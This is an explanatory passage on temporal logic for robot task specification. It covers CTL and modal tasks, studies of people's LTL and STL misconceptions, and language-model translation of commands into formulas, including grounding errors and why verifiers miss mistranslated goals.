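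De Giacomo and Vardi showed that LDLf can express every property of finite traces that a finite automaton can check, and that deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is no harder in the worst case than for LTLf. The planning method of Brafman and colleagues accepts both logics. Like reward machines, neither logic can express properties that require unlimited counting, such as that deliveries must equal requests when the number of requests has no limit.

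### Keeping a way back

"You should always be able to return to the start" is a reasonable instruction for a robot, but it concerns what the robot could do, rather than what it does. Suppose two robots each wait in a storeroom all day, one with the door open and the other with the door locked behind it. Only the first could return to the start, but both produce the same trace, so every LTL formula about where the robot is has the same truth value for both.

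Computation tree logic (CTL) can express the difference because it considers all the ways a run could continue from a given state. It puts A, "on every continuation", or E, "on at least one continuation", in front of each temporal operator. If p means "the robot is at the start", the formula

AG EF p

is true when, from every state the robot might get into, at least one continuation leads back to the start. The robot does not have to go back. CTL isn't simply stronger than LTL, however: it cannot express the settle pattern FG a.

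Whether a robot satisfies AG EF p depends on which continuations count. If they include everything the robot could do, the formula is false in any building where the robot could trap itself, even if its policy avoids the trap. If they include only what its policy does, a robot that chooses to wait beside an open door fails, because its policy never takes it back to a state where p holds. The instruction needs "every" (A) to range over what the policy may lead to, and "at least one" (E) over what the building allows.

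Skalse and Abate define a class of tasks that handles this, which they call "modal" because the tasks concern what is possible or impossible. A modal reward R(s, a, τ) depends on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities, τ. In their example, the robot gets 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it can't return to the start. They prove that for any modal reward and any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on τ makes no real difference.

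LTL can express the same instruction for one building at a time. Let r be true in every state from which the robot can reach the start. The instruction is then G r. If the MDP is known, a program can find these states by searching backwards from the start. But r depends on the building's layout and the robot's abilities, so someone has to work it out again whenever either changes. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for environments that nobody has mapped in advance.

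They want such tasks partly for a practical reason: a robot trained in a simulator might learn to avoid unsafe states but pass very close to them, because the simulator underestimates the risk. Instructing the robot to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves a margin for such errors. They also connect modal tasks with research on avoiding side effects.

EF p is a weak requirement, though, because it is true even if the only way back is a door that opens once in a billion tries. A designer will usually also want a minimum probability of return. A robot in an unfamiliar building also can't always find out whether r is true. If the storeroom door has stayed shut for a thousand tries, it may be locked or just stuck, and without a known p_min, more failures won't settle which.

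## Mistakes people make in writing and reading formulas

LTL can express the coffee errand and many tasks like it, but someone still has to write the correct formula. If the writer misunderstands an operator, the stated goal differs from the intended task, and the planner works from the formula as written.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, made the first detailed study of what people get wrong in LTL. The project began after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it.

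### Four rounds of questions

The study ran in four rounds from 2020 to 2022. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course at a US university made up questions for one another and answered them, and their answers suggested 15 possible misconceptions. The later rounds tested these with a fixed set of questions of three kinds:

- English to LTL: write a formula for a sentence such as "The Red light cannot stay on for three states in a row";
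- LTL to English: put a formula into words;
- trace satisfaction: decide whether a given trace satisfies a given formula.

Round 2 had 57 students from the next year's course. Round 3 had 29 researchers who had all encountered LTL before, 22 of whom worked at least partly in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. Round 4 had 11 more students, who explained their reasoning aloud as they answered. The questions were about a panel of coloured lights or, in round 4, a locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight. The table shows the share of wrong answers for the two translation tasks.

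| Task | Round 2 (students) | Round 3 (researchers) | Round 4 (students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

In every group, people made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. Trace questions were easier still. In round 2, 64 of the 513 answers to them showed a misconception, and in round 3, 4 of the 116 did.

The 28% figure for researchers is imprecise because each of them wrote only two formulas, so it represents about 16 wrong answers out of 58. Some of the students' errors came from the English wording. For "Blue will turn on", Greenman and colleagues expected F B, but some students wrote ¬B ∧ F B, presumably because a light that is already on can't turn on. In round 2, the graders classed 18 answers as correct for a reasonable but unintended reading of this kind. People can also write a correct formula while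 misunderstanding part of it. For example, (x U y) ∧ F y is equivalent to x U y, and someone who adds F y may well believe that x U y doesn't guarantee that y eventually holds.

All the students came from one course with one instructor, and none had a program to test their formulas on. The study also didn't compare formulas with reward functions, so it can't show whether people would have stated the same tasks more accurately as rewards. On the other hand, the formulas were much shorter than those for many real robot tasks, and longer formulas give people more chances to make mistakes.

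### Four common misconceptions

Two of the researchers sorted the wrong answers into categories. The table shows four of the misconceptions they found, each with a trace on which the correct and mistaken readings give different results. R and B mean that the red and blue lights are on, and the last set in each trace repeats forever.

| Misconception | Formula | Trace | Correct reading | Mistaken reading |
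|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing "always" | R → XXX R | ∅ {R} ∅ | true | false |
| Weak until | R U B | {R} | false | true |
| Exclusive until | R U B | {R} {R, B} ∅ | true | false |
| Eager "eventually" | F(R ∧ X G ¬R) | {R} ∅ {R} ∅ | true | false |

A formula with no temporal operator in front concerns position 0. R → XXX R therefore means that if red is on at the start, it is on again three steps later. Four of the researchers took it to mean "whenever red is on". Errors with "always", mostly leaving it out, were also the most common kind when people wrote formulas, with 47 cases in round 2 alone. Suppose someone writes ¬l instead of G ¬l in the coffee errand. The formula F(k ∧ F o) ∧ ¬l keeps the robot out of the lab only at position 0, so trace C, the short cut through the lab, satisfies it.

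R U B requires blue to come on at some point, but many people think that red can stay on for ever. A separate operator, weak until, allows that and is defined as R W B = (R U B) ∨ G R. About half the students in round 2 confused the two, as did 9 of the 11 in round 4 and two of the researchers. The confusion can give a robot an extra task. Someone who wants the robot to stay out of the lab unless it gets permission might write ¬l U permission. The planner must then find a way to get permission, even if the robot has no reason to enter the lab. If nobody is there to grant it, no behaviour satisfies the formula.

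The exclusive reading of *until* adds the condition that R must stop when B starts. English is ambiguous on this point, and *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. If a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full, it may still be at the dock afterwards. If its motor is always on until it reaches the destination, most listeners expect the motor to stop there. The formula *on* U *dest* lets the motor keep running after arrival. To require it to stop at the destination, the writer needs *on* U (¬*on* ∧ *dest*). In the 2022 study, the exclusive reading affected 24 reading and trace answers in round 2 but none of the written formulas. Greenman and colleagues still had little confidence that people could use *until* correctly, because so many misapplied it in other ways.

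The fourth misconception is that F refers to the first time something happens. Asked for a formula that makes red come on in exactly one position, people wrote F(R ∧ X G ¬R), "at some point red is on, and after that it is always off". This formula also allows red to come on several times, because F can refer to the last of them. A correct formula is ¬R U (R ∧ X G ¬R), which keeps red off until the only time it comes on. Twelve students in round 2, three in round 4 and two formal methods researchers made this mistake. Greenman and colleagues noticed the same assumption in *The Logical Options Framework*, a 2021 robotics paper by Araki and others. F(o ∧ X G ¬o) doesn't ensure that a robot disturbs the office only once, because the robot can visit any number of times before it leaves for good.

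### Errors that come from English

Several other mistakes come from habits of ordinary language. Some people wrote x ∧ y for "x and then y", although ∧ requires both to be true at the same moment. For the coffee errand this would give k ∧ o, which is never true, because the robot can't be in the kitchen and the office at once. Other people assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula specifies a change, but LTL has no such default. F R requires the red light to be on at at least one moment and allows it to be on or off at any other.

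English keywords can add to these mistakes. Round 2 used Electrum, an extension of the modelling language Alloy that writes the operator X as "after". Some students wrote formulas such as "Red after (not Red)", using "after" to join two clauses as in English. In Electrum, "after" applies only to what follows it, and a space between two terms counted as "and", so the program accepted the formula but gave it a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator "next_state" for round 4, and Alloy's board agreed that a space on the same line would no longer count as "and".

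Another common mistake was to add an operator that doesn't belong, as in (G R) U ¬R, which is equivalent to ¬R. If red is off at position 0, the right-hand side is already true and the left-hand side never has to hold. If red is on at position 0, the formula requires red to stay on forever and also to go off, which is impossible. Greenman and colleagues call the formula unsatisfiable, which shows that even people who study these errors can overlook the case where *until* is satisfied immediately.

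### The epoxy floor and the meaning of "next"

The robot-planning tutorial by Tumova and colleagues has ¬G epoxy where it needs G ¬epoxy. Their robot starts at a charger in the lab, off the epoxy, so it satisfies the printed condition before it moves. After that, it can stay on the epoxy indefinitely without violating the condition.

Their worked example doesn't expose the slip. They test the whole specification on two trajectories, one of which fails because the robot leaves the wifi range. The labels they list for the other don't include epoxy, so that part of the route is consistent with both the printed and the intended condition. The specification also requires the robot to "recharge" again and again, but their complete list of propositions has "charger", not "recharge". A human reader can easily guess what they mean, but a program might reject the formula, or treat the unknown proposition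 as always false and report that the task is impossible.

Another of the tutorial's requirements is G(kitchen → X room). Whether the robot satisfies it depends on when a new position in the trace begins. In all four rows of the table below, the robot goes directly from the kitchen to the meeting room.

| A new position begins | Trace of the visit | G(kitchen → X room) |
|---|---|---|
| when the labels change | {kitchen} {room} | true |
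| when the robot enters a new grid cell, and the kitchen has two | {kitchen} {kitchen} {room} | false |
| every second, and the robot spends two in the kitchen | {kitchen} {kitchen} {room} | false |
| when the labels change, and someone puts down a cup | {kitchen} {kitchen, cup} {room, cup} | false |

The last row uses the tutorial's convention, as the first row does, but adds a proposition for whether a cup is on the table. When someone puts a cup down during the robot's visit, the labels change and a new position begins with the robot still in the kitchen. So a designer can break this requirement by adding an unrelated proposition.

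The formula G(kitchen → (kitchen U room)) is true in all four rows because it doesn't contain X, and repeating a position doesn't affect F, G or U. The "exactly once" formula is harder to repair. With o for the office, ¬o U (o ∧ X G ¬o) allows one visit of any length under the first convention, as long as no other label changes during the visit. With one position per second, the formula requires the robot to leave the office after a single position.

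Leaving out X doesn't help if the samples are too far apart. If a robot enters and leaves the epoxy between two samples, "epoxy" never appears in the trace, so the trace satisfies even the correct formula, G ¬epoxy.

### Finite traces and a tutor

The group's next study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covered LTLf and collected more than 3,000 answers from five surveys. Two classes of students at a UK university, who had just had lectures on both logics, got 21% and 25% of their written formulas wrong. Attendees of a 2023 symposium on finite-trace logics and some of their colleagues got 34% wrong. Students in a US course on embedded systems got 66% wrong before their lecture on LTL and 63% wrong afterwards, on harder questions.

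The symposium figure doesn't show that experts are worse than students. The attendees had 15 minutes for the survey, each answered only a random selection of the questions, and fewer than half of the 24 described themselves as knowledgeable about LTLf. But the UK students had more time and recent practice, and still got at least a fifth of their formulas wrong.

Some of the new errors concern the end of the trace. Four people described red ∧ ¬X blue as "the first position is red and the second is not blue". This description misses the one-position trace {red}, which satisfies the formula because X blue is false when there is no second position. Another task was to write an LTL formula meaning that green is on in the final position. The right answer was that no such formula exists, because an infinite trace has no final position, but six answers were F G green, which would have been correct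 in LTLf.

The US students also took X to cover the present position as well as the next one, a misconception that the 2022 study had considered and dropped. Eleven answers used G ¬XXX R to say that red cannot stay on for three positions in a row. This formula bans red from position 3 onwards but allows it at positions 0, 1 and 2, a run that the sentence rules out. A correct formula is G ¬(R ∧ X R ∧ XX R). The eager reading of "eventually" also appeared again, in answers from 14 people.

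Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, built the catalogue of errors into a free online tutor. The tutor takes a correct formula and rewrites it as someone with a particular misconception would. Take G(e → F h), "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later". The rewritten versions include:

- e → F h, with "always" missing;
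- G(e → h), with "eventually" missing;
- F(e → h), with "eventually" in place of "always".

The tutor takes the wrong options in its multiple-choice questions from the catalogue of errors, so a wrong choice suggests what the user has misunderstood. By April 2025, about 254 users had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. The most common problem was again a missing "always", at 29% of the wrong answers. Expecting a formula to be stronger than it is accounted for another 24%, and confusing how F, G and U apply to different positions accounted for 19%. These shares partly depend on the tutor's design, because it offers only errors from the catalogue and asks more questions about whatever a user has recently got wrong.

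### Judging what a formula allows

Many papers on autonomous systems call temporal logic formulas interpretable, meaning roughly that people can read them and understand how the system will behave. To look for evidence of this, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made this kind of claim. Three cited relevant social science, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors. Their single search of one database may have missed papers that did run such tests.

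They then ran a test themselves, with 62 participants from the general public and from formal methods research groups. Participants saw a grid set up for a game of capture the flag, together with an STL specification for the blue team. To win, blue has to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding the red agents, which in this version never move. Participants chose between three answers:

- the specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins;
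- it is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it;
- it is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

A specification that requires blue to fetch the flag and bring it home, but includes no condition about red agents, is invalid if blue could run into a red agent on the way.

This task required people to consider every behaviour that would satisfy the specification, as a designer must before giving a formula to a planner. The LTL surveys tested different skills, since people only had to put a formula into words or compare it with one trace.

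On average, participants got 13.6 of their 30 questions right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Most of the errors came from approving bad specifications. Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. They add that Rick Vinter found a similar bias among computer scientists checking specifications in Z, a language for describing software.

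Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats. Putting a formula into plain words evidently doesn't make it much easier to see which behaviours it allows.

People who knew more about formal methods scored somewhat higher, though their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. With only 13 people, the test could have missed a small difference. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice.

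Siu and colleagues also reanalysed the trace questions from the 2022 LTL study and found signs of the same bias. Students had more trouble with traces that violated the formula than with traces that satisfied it. This is weaker evidence than the game, because the weak reading of *until* could produce the same pattern. Most students in round 4 had this misconception, and the trace that reveals it violates the formula.

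Siu and colleagues don't treat 45% as an estimate of how well people would check a real robot, because the experiment differed from real work. The participants were all new to the task and had only a short introduction with practice questions. They earned more for correct answers, but approving a bad specification cost them no more than any other mistake. They also couldn't watch example runs or use a program to search for a losing plan.

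One suggested remedy is better training. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to help people validate robot behaviour from STL, but the task remained difficult.

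## Turning spoken commands into formulas

Most people who give orders to robots will say what they want in ordinary language, and a program will translate it into a formula. This spares them from learning LTL, but the program has to determine whether a condition should hold once or always, and what "until" requires. It also has to work out what a phrase like "the store on Main Street" refers to. Participants in the studies of human errors did not have to do this, because the questions supplied the propositions.

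### One command in three steps

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, describe a translator called Lang2LTL. One of their examples is, in effect, "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank." Turning it into a formula takes three steps:

1. Find the structure of the sentence. Two phrases name places, and "but only after" makes the bank a condition on going to the store. With letters in place of the phrases, the command becomes "Go to A, but only after visiting B". Researchers call this replacement lifting.
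2. Choose the temporal operators. The lifted sentence becomes F A ∧ (¬A U B).
3. Ground the letters in things the robot can detect. Lang2LTL has a database in which each landmark has an identifier, a description and a function that checks whether the robot is there. A becomes *walmart* and B becomes *chase*, so the final formula is F *walmart* ∧ (¬*walmart* U *chase*).

(Lang2LTL grounds the phrases before it chooses the operators, but the result is the same.) Each step can fail while the other two succeed.

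| Step that fails | Mistake | Formula | What the robot may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | drops the second clause | F *walmart* | skip the bank |
| Operators | writes "the bank, then the store" | F(*chase* ∧ F *walmart*) | go to the store, the bank and the store again |
| Grounding | picks another bank | F *walmart* ∧ (¬*walmart* U *citibank*) | visit the wrong bank |

All three formulas are well formed, and a planner would accept any of them.

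### From fixed vocabularies to Lang2LTL

The first neural systems treated the task as machine translation. In 2018, Nakul Gopalan and colleagues trained a sequence-to-sequence network, which converts one string of symbols into another, on English commands paired with formulas in geometric LTL, the variant whose operators expire. In *Planning with State Abstractions for Non-Markovian Task Specifications* (2019), Oh, Patel and colleagues used the same kind of network to direct a drone through a simulated three-floor building. Their corpus had 810 crowd-sourced commands for 27 formulas. A speech recogniser turned the operator's spoken commands into text, which the network translated into formulas. For example, a command to visit the red room by way of landmark 1, and then the blue room, became F(landmark 1 ∧ F(red room ∧ F blue room)).

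Such a network learns the names of places together with the grammar, so it needs new training data for each new building. Lang2LTL avoids this by handling the names separately. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places. A second model turns each phrase and each landmark description in the database into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system matches each phrase to the landmark with the most similar list. A third model translates the lifted sentence. Liu and colleagues trained this third model on 1,156 commands, which they expanded to 49,655 by swapping the placeholder letters.

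On 2,100 commands about landmarks in 21 cities, Lang2LTL identified landmark phrases with 98.0% accuracy and matched them to landmarks with 98.2% accuracy. A physical robot used it to follow 52 commands in two indoor environments. Without training on Gopalan's commands, Lang2LTL translated 78% of them correctly, compared with 96% for Gopalan's network, which had been trained on that domain, and less than 3% for an earlier system built for city maps.

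Accuracy fell when the right formula had a structure missing from the training data, and Liu and colleagues call this an open challenge. Splitting the system into modules therefore helped more with new places than with new kinds of task.

### Dropped clauses and missing operators

Large language models can now translate requirements into formulas without special training. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this works outside academic examples, using 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that points the craft or its solar panels at the Sun and one that manages its thrusters. Given only an instruction to translate, GPT-4o got 44% right (49 of 112) and DeepSeek-V3 got 35%.

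GPT-4o recovered 98.5% of the propositions in the reference formulas but had trouble combining them. The requirements averaged 44 tokens (words or parts of words), and 63% had conditions nested at least two deep, compared with 15 tokens and 10% in the academic benchmarks. Ma and colleagues therefore had the model split each requirement into a tree of conditions and connectives, and used fixed rules to convert the tree into a formula. With this method, GPT-4o got 99 of the 112 right (88%), compared with 65% without the tree.

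More recent models do better with simple prompts. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested six models from 2025 on 15 requirements from public software documents. Each model translated each requirement five times, for a total of 450 formulas. The success rate for a single attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The scores imply that about 115 formulas were wrong, and these contained 137 errors.

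| Error | Count | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 | 23% |
| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 | 21% |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is violated | 23 | 17% |
| An expected temporal operator is missing | 18 | 13% |
| The answer defines propositions that the formula never uses | 12 | 9% |
| A proposition has a "not" built into it | 8 | 6% |
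| The formula adds an implication that the requirement lacks | 7 | 5% |
| An operator is misused | 6 | 4% |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 | 1% |

One formula can contain several errors, so these counts do not give the share of formulas with each error. Some of the errors are matters of style, such as an unused proposition or one with a "not" built into it, and don't necessarily change which behaviours satisfy the formula.

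The failures were concentrated. Two of the 15 requirements account for about 47 of the wrong formulas. One lets an operator override an automatic mode except during two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p),

where a means that the automatic mode is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means "override is permitted". This requires permission when neither condition holds, but it places no restriction on what happens when one does. A system that permits an override during EMCON satisfies it. The missing part is G((e ∨ h) → ¬p). A robot's owner who says "you may use the lift except during a fire alarm" could get the same mistake, a formula that makes the lift available on ordinary days and doesn't keep the robot out of it during a fire.

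The other difficult requirement allows the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. Many of the formulas covered the talker or the listeners but not both. Both difficult requirements concern permission. LTL describes what happens, so a translator has to express permission through a proposition such as "override is permitted" and then say when it must be false. All 30 translations of another requirement, about retrying a failed connection until one of several things happens, were correct, even though Newcomb and Ochoa had rated it hard. The translations probably succeeded because the sentence has nearly the same structure as the formula.

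### Matching the reference and matching the speaker

In most of these tests, a translation counts as correct if it is equivalent to a reference formula that somebody wrote. A program can check equivalence exactly by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates the other. But the reference only records how its writer understood the command. The speaker may have meant something else, and the writer may have made a mistake with the logic.

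Ma and colleagues took more care than most. Two annotators translated each requirement, experts settled their disagreements and a senior engineer reviewed the result. Even so, one of their printed references looks wrong. It concerns a system that measures angles with two navigation modules. While both are in use, the input angle must be a weighted average of their readings, unless the system switches to a single module or the GPS signal returns. Let d mean that both modules are in use, w that the angle is the weighted average, and e that one of the two exceptions has occurred. The two formulas are then:

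- reference: G(d → (w U e))
- GPT-4o: G((d ∧ ¬e) → w)

Ma and colleagues count GPT-4o's formula as an error because it lacks *until*. But by the standard definition, w U e requires e to happen eventually. A system that never regains its GPS signal therefore violates the reference formula, even if it uses both modules correctly forever. The original sentence doesn't imply that the signal will return, so the correct operator is weak until, which students in the LTL studies also confused with *until*. If the system stops using both modules only when e occurs, G(d → (w W e)) is equivalent to the formula GPT-4o wrote.

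A second example contains the words "the output will be set". The reference formula allows a delay, while GPT-4o's formula requires the output to be set at once. The engineers could have wanted either. It is unknown how many of GPT-4o's 63 failures are of this kind, but the 44% figure partly measures agreement with the annotators' conventions.

The academic benchmarks have similar problems. *NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) audited four of them and removed 18 sentence-formula pairs because the formula was wrong, was always true or always false, or changed its meaning on finite traces. In one benchmark, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

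The audit also found many sentences like "First go to AP1, then proceed to AP2 and stay there." On a strict reading, the robot must not visit AP2 before AP1; on a loose reading it may, as long as it goes to AP1 at some point and later settles at AP2. The same ambiguity came up in Trace D of the coffee errand, where the robot visited the office early. Two of the benchmarks consistently use the loose reading. Saha and colleagues prefer the strict one because a person who says "first" presumably means that the order matters.

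After they removed 60 pairs on which the two readings differ, the accuracy of ordinary prompting rose from 76.5% to 97.4% on one benchmark and from 86.2% to 93.4% on the other. So most of the apparent errors on the first benchmark were disagreements about what the sentence meant. Neither score measures what a person speaking such a sentence would have wanted.

Translations of real rules differ more often. Saha and colleagues had two language models, each at two settings, translate sections of Virginia's driving law, which average 273 words. All four formulas were equivalent for 25% of the sections, compared with 87% for a benchmark whose sentences average 9 words. The driving laws had no reference formulas, so for each of 106 laws, reviewers looked at one trace that violates the final translation and judged whether it also breaks the law. It did in 89 cases, or 84%. This is a weak test, because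 a formula that forbids only half of what the law forbids can still pass.

### One sentence with two structures

Sometimes every word is clear and the sentence is still ambiguous. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, use the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A." The phrase "while avoiding A" can belong to "reach C" alone or to the whole command. With a, b and c for being in each region, the two readings in STL are:

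- narrow: F[0,10] b ∨ (F[0,10] c ∧ G[0,10] ¬a)
- wide: F[0,10] (b ∨ c) ∧ G[0,10] ¬a

Suppose the robot crosses A at second 4 and arrives at B at second 8. This satisfies the narrow reading, which puts no condition on the route to B, but violates the wide one. The reverse can't happen, because every path that satisfies the wide reading also satisfies the narrow one. A robot that follows the wide reading when the narrow one was intended takes a longer route than necessary or finds none. If it follows the narrow reading when the wide one was intended, it may drive through A.

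Fushimi and colleagues' parser, which keeps several readings and scores them, gives the narrow reading 68% and the wide one 32%. For a command that allows the robot 10 seconds to reach B and continues "and then reach C within 15 seconds while avoiding A", it gives 99% to the reading in which the robot has to avoid A only on the second leg. The parser bases these scores on grammar alone and has no information about what A is. A human listener who knew that A was a flight of stairs would choose the wide reading without hesitation.

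The researchers also asked ChatGPT to list the readings of five ambiguous sentences. It found 11 of the 14 that they had identified by hand, but neither of the two for the command about B and then C. One of its attempts was

F[0,10](b ∧ F[0,15](c ∧ G[0,15] ¬a)).

Here the ban on A begins when the robot arrives at C. The robot may drive through A on the way and must then stay out of it for 15 seconds, which is nearly the opposite of what anyone would mean.

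Even the hand-made list leaves out a plausible reading. Both formulas for the original command keep the robot out of A for the full 10 seconds. A robot that skips B, reaches C at second 3 and enters A at second 6 violates both of them. But someone who wanted the robot to avoid A only on the way would call that a success. If the condition applies to both destinations, the formula for this reading is ¬a U[0,10] (b ∨ c).

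### From words to symbols

A translator that gets the formula's structure and operators right still has to match the speaker's words to the propositions that the robot's software uses. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLTL-Bench, a benchmark that tests this step separately. It generates sentences from 43 templates in three settings. In the warehouse setting, for example, "the long chair" has to become *bench* and "the glass for alcoholic beverage" *wine_glass*. The table shows the best result in each setting.

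| Task | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the phrases (average overlap with the correct ones) | 94% | 97% | 93% |
| Translating the lifted sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Matching one phrase to its symbol | 82% | 70% | 34% |
| Matching every phrase in a sentence | 69% | 51% | 13% |
| Whole translation | 54% | 60% | 46% |

NL2TL, a small model trained for the task, got the perfect scores in the second row. General-purpose models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini) did the grounding, which was by far the weakest step. These models were modest even in 2025, so we can infer little from the figures about the best current ones.

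In the last row, the whole system puzzlingly does better than its own grounding step in two of the settings. The row probably doesn't measure how many formulas are fully correct, because its figures are almost identical to those from a separate test, in which a formula passes if it is true on one sample trace and false on another. A wrong formula can easily pass that test. For the coffee errand, F k ∧ F o ∧ G ¬l is true on trace A and false on trace C, as it should be, but it is also wrongly true on trace B, in which the robot goes to the office before the kitchen.

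The same group then developed a better method for grounding. In English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *GinSign*, a small language model chooses from a list of the actions, objects and places that the robot's software recognises. It first picks an action, such as *deliver*, and then considers only objects and places of the type that this action takes. "Find the bookbag and then deliver it to shipping" becomes

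F(*search*(*backpack*) ∧ F *deliver*(*backpack*, *loading_dock*)).

On VLTL-Bench, Lang2LTL got the lifted formula right every time, but after grounding only 74% of its formulas were correct for traffic lights, 59% for search and rescue and 39% for the warehouse. GinSign scored 98%, 93% and 95%, though it had trained on the same three settings. When the researchers left one setting out of the training and tested on it, the F1 score for objects and places, which penalises both wrong and missed matches, was between 61% and 73%, compared with 91% to 98% when all three were included. The method also needs a complete list in advance, so it cannot handle an object missing from it.

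### From symbols to detectors

GinSign stops once it has chosen a symbol, so *loading_dock* is the right answer on the benchmark even if the robot's map has the dock in the wrong place. The labelling function must still assign each proposition the correct truth value.

Suppose someone tells a robot to stay in the kitchen until the table is clean. The formula k U *clean* is a reasonable translation. But if the detector for *clean* checks only that the camera sees no objects on the table, the robot can satisfy the formula by staying until it has cleared away the plates, then leave with the table still sticky. The proposition k in the coffee errand has the same weakness because it doesn't depend on the coffee.

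"Keep a safe distance from people" has a simple translation, G *safe*. Suppose the detector measures from the centre of the robot's base to the nearest person's legs and reports *safe* at 1 metre or more. If the robot's arm reaches 80 centimetres from that centre, its gripper can be 20 centimetres from the person while the formula remains true. Writing the rule in STL, as "always, distance ≥ 1", makes the threshold explicit but doesn't specify which two points to measure between.

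Other detectors leave out facts that matter for planning. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robotic manipulation, discusses planners that reduce a cluttered scene to a yes-or-no proposition such as "reachable". If other objects block the way to a cup that the software has labelled reachable, the task planner can produce a logical sequence of steps that the motion planner rejects. The two planners may then repeat this cycle without the robot ever moving.

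### Tasks that the sensors cannot express

A better detector is not always possible. *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) proved that some tasks have a simple formula in terms of the robot's true position but none in terms of its actions and sensor readings.

One example is a corridor of ten cells. A robot can move one cell left or right, and stays where it is if it hits an end wall. It has no sensors and doesn't know where it starts. Its task is to visit the leftmost cell, cell 1. If x₁ means "the robot is in cell 1", the formula for this task is F x₁.

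Suppose the robot always moves right. It has already completed the task if it started in cell 1, but it never will if it started in cell 2. Its actions are the same in both cases, so any formula about actions has the same truth value in both and therefore cannot express the task.

The designer can use a stronger formula about actions to require nine moves to the left in a row, which take the robot to cell 1 from anywhere in the corridor. But this is a different task, because a robot that started in cell 1 and moved right fails it. A sensor that detects the left wall would remove the problem.

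Propositions can also describe what the robot knows. Sakçak and colleagues consider a version in which x₁ is true whenever cell 1 is a possible position, given everything the robot has done and sensed so far. After one move to the left, the possible positions are cells 1 to 9. F x₁ is then already true, although the robot may be in cell 9. To require the robot to be certain that it is in cell 1, the designer has to rule out the other cells by writing F(x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬x₁₀). Sakçak and colleagues emphasise that a reader cannot tell from the formula F x₁ alone whether it refers to where the robot is or where it might be.

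This difference is easy to miss in simulation, because the program can read the robot's true position directly. On a real robot, the same formula may need a different labelling function, which may change what the formula means.

### Why later checks miss the error

Robots have many safeguards between the formula and the motors, such as a verifier that can prove a plan satisfies the formula and a monitor that can detect violations while the robot moves. Kim and colleagues point out that if the system has misinterpreted the goal or the constraints, these later checks apply to the wrong task.

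Suppose the translator turns the command about the bank and the store into F(*chase* ∧ F *walmart*). The planner sends the robot to the store, then the bank, then the store again, perhaps because the store is on the way. The verifier correctly confirms that this plan satisfies the formula, and the monitor correctly reports no violation. But the robot has gone to the store before the bank, which the speaker had ruled out.

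A translation error tends to be easier to notice when it makes the formula impossible to satisfy than when it leaves out a condition. Kim and colleagues describe translations that turn several safety rules into contradictory conditions. The planner then finds no solution, which gives someone a reason to check the formula. When a translation leaves out a condition, the planner has fewer constraints to satisfy and returns a plan as usual. Ma and colleagues call well-formed but wrong translations "silent failures". In Newcomb and Ochoa's count, the most common error was leaving out part of the requirement.

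## Plans that satisfy the formula but not the intention

Let T be the set of behaviours that satisfy the formula, and I the set that the person would accept. A behaviour that is in T but not in I satisfies only the letter of the formula. A mistake in the formula leads a robot to do something unwanted only if the planner picks such a behaviour.

The formula can also forbid behaviours that the person would have welcomed, which are those in I but not in T. This kind of mistake can slow the robot down or leave it with no plan, but it can't by itself produce an unwanted plan. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) compare formulas by the sets of traces that satisfy them. They call φ strictly weaker than ψ if every trace that satisfies ψ also satisfies φ, and some traces satisfy φ but not ψ.

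### The short cut through the lab

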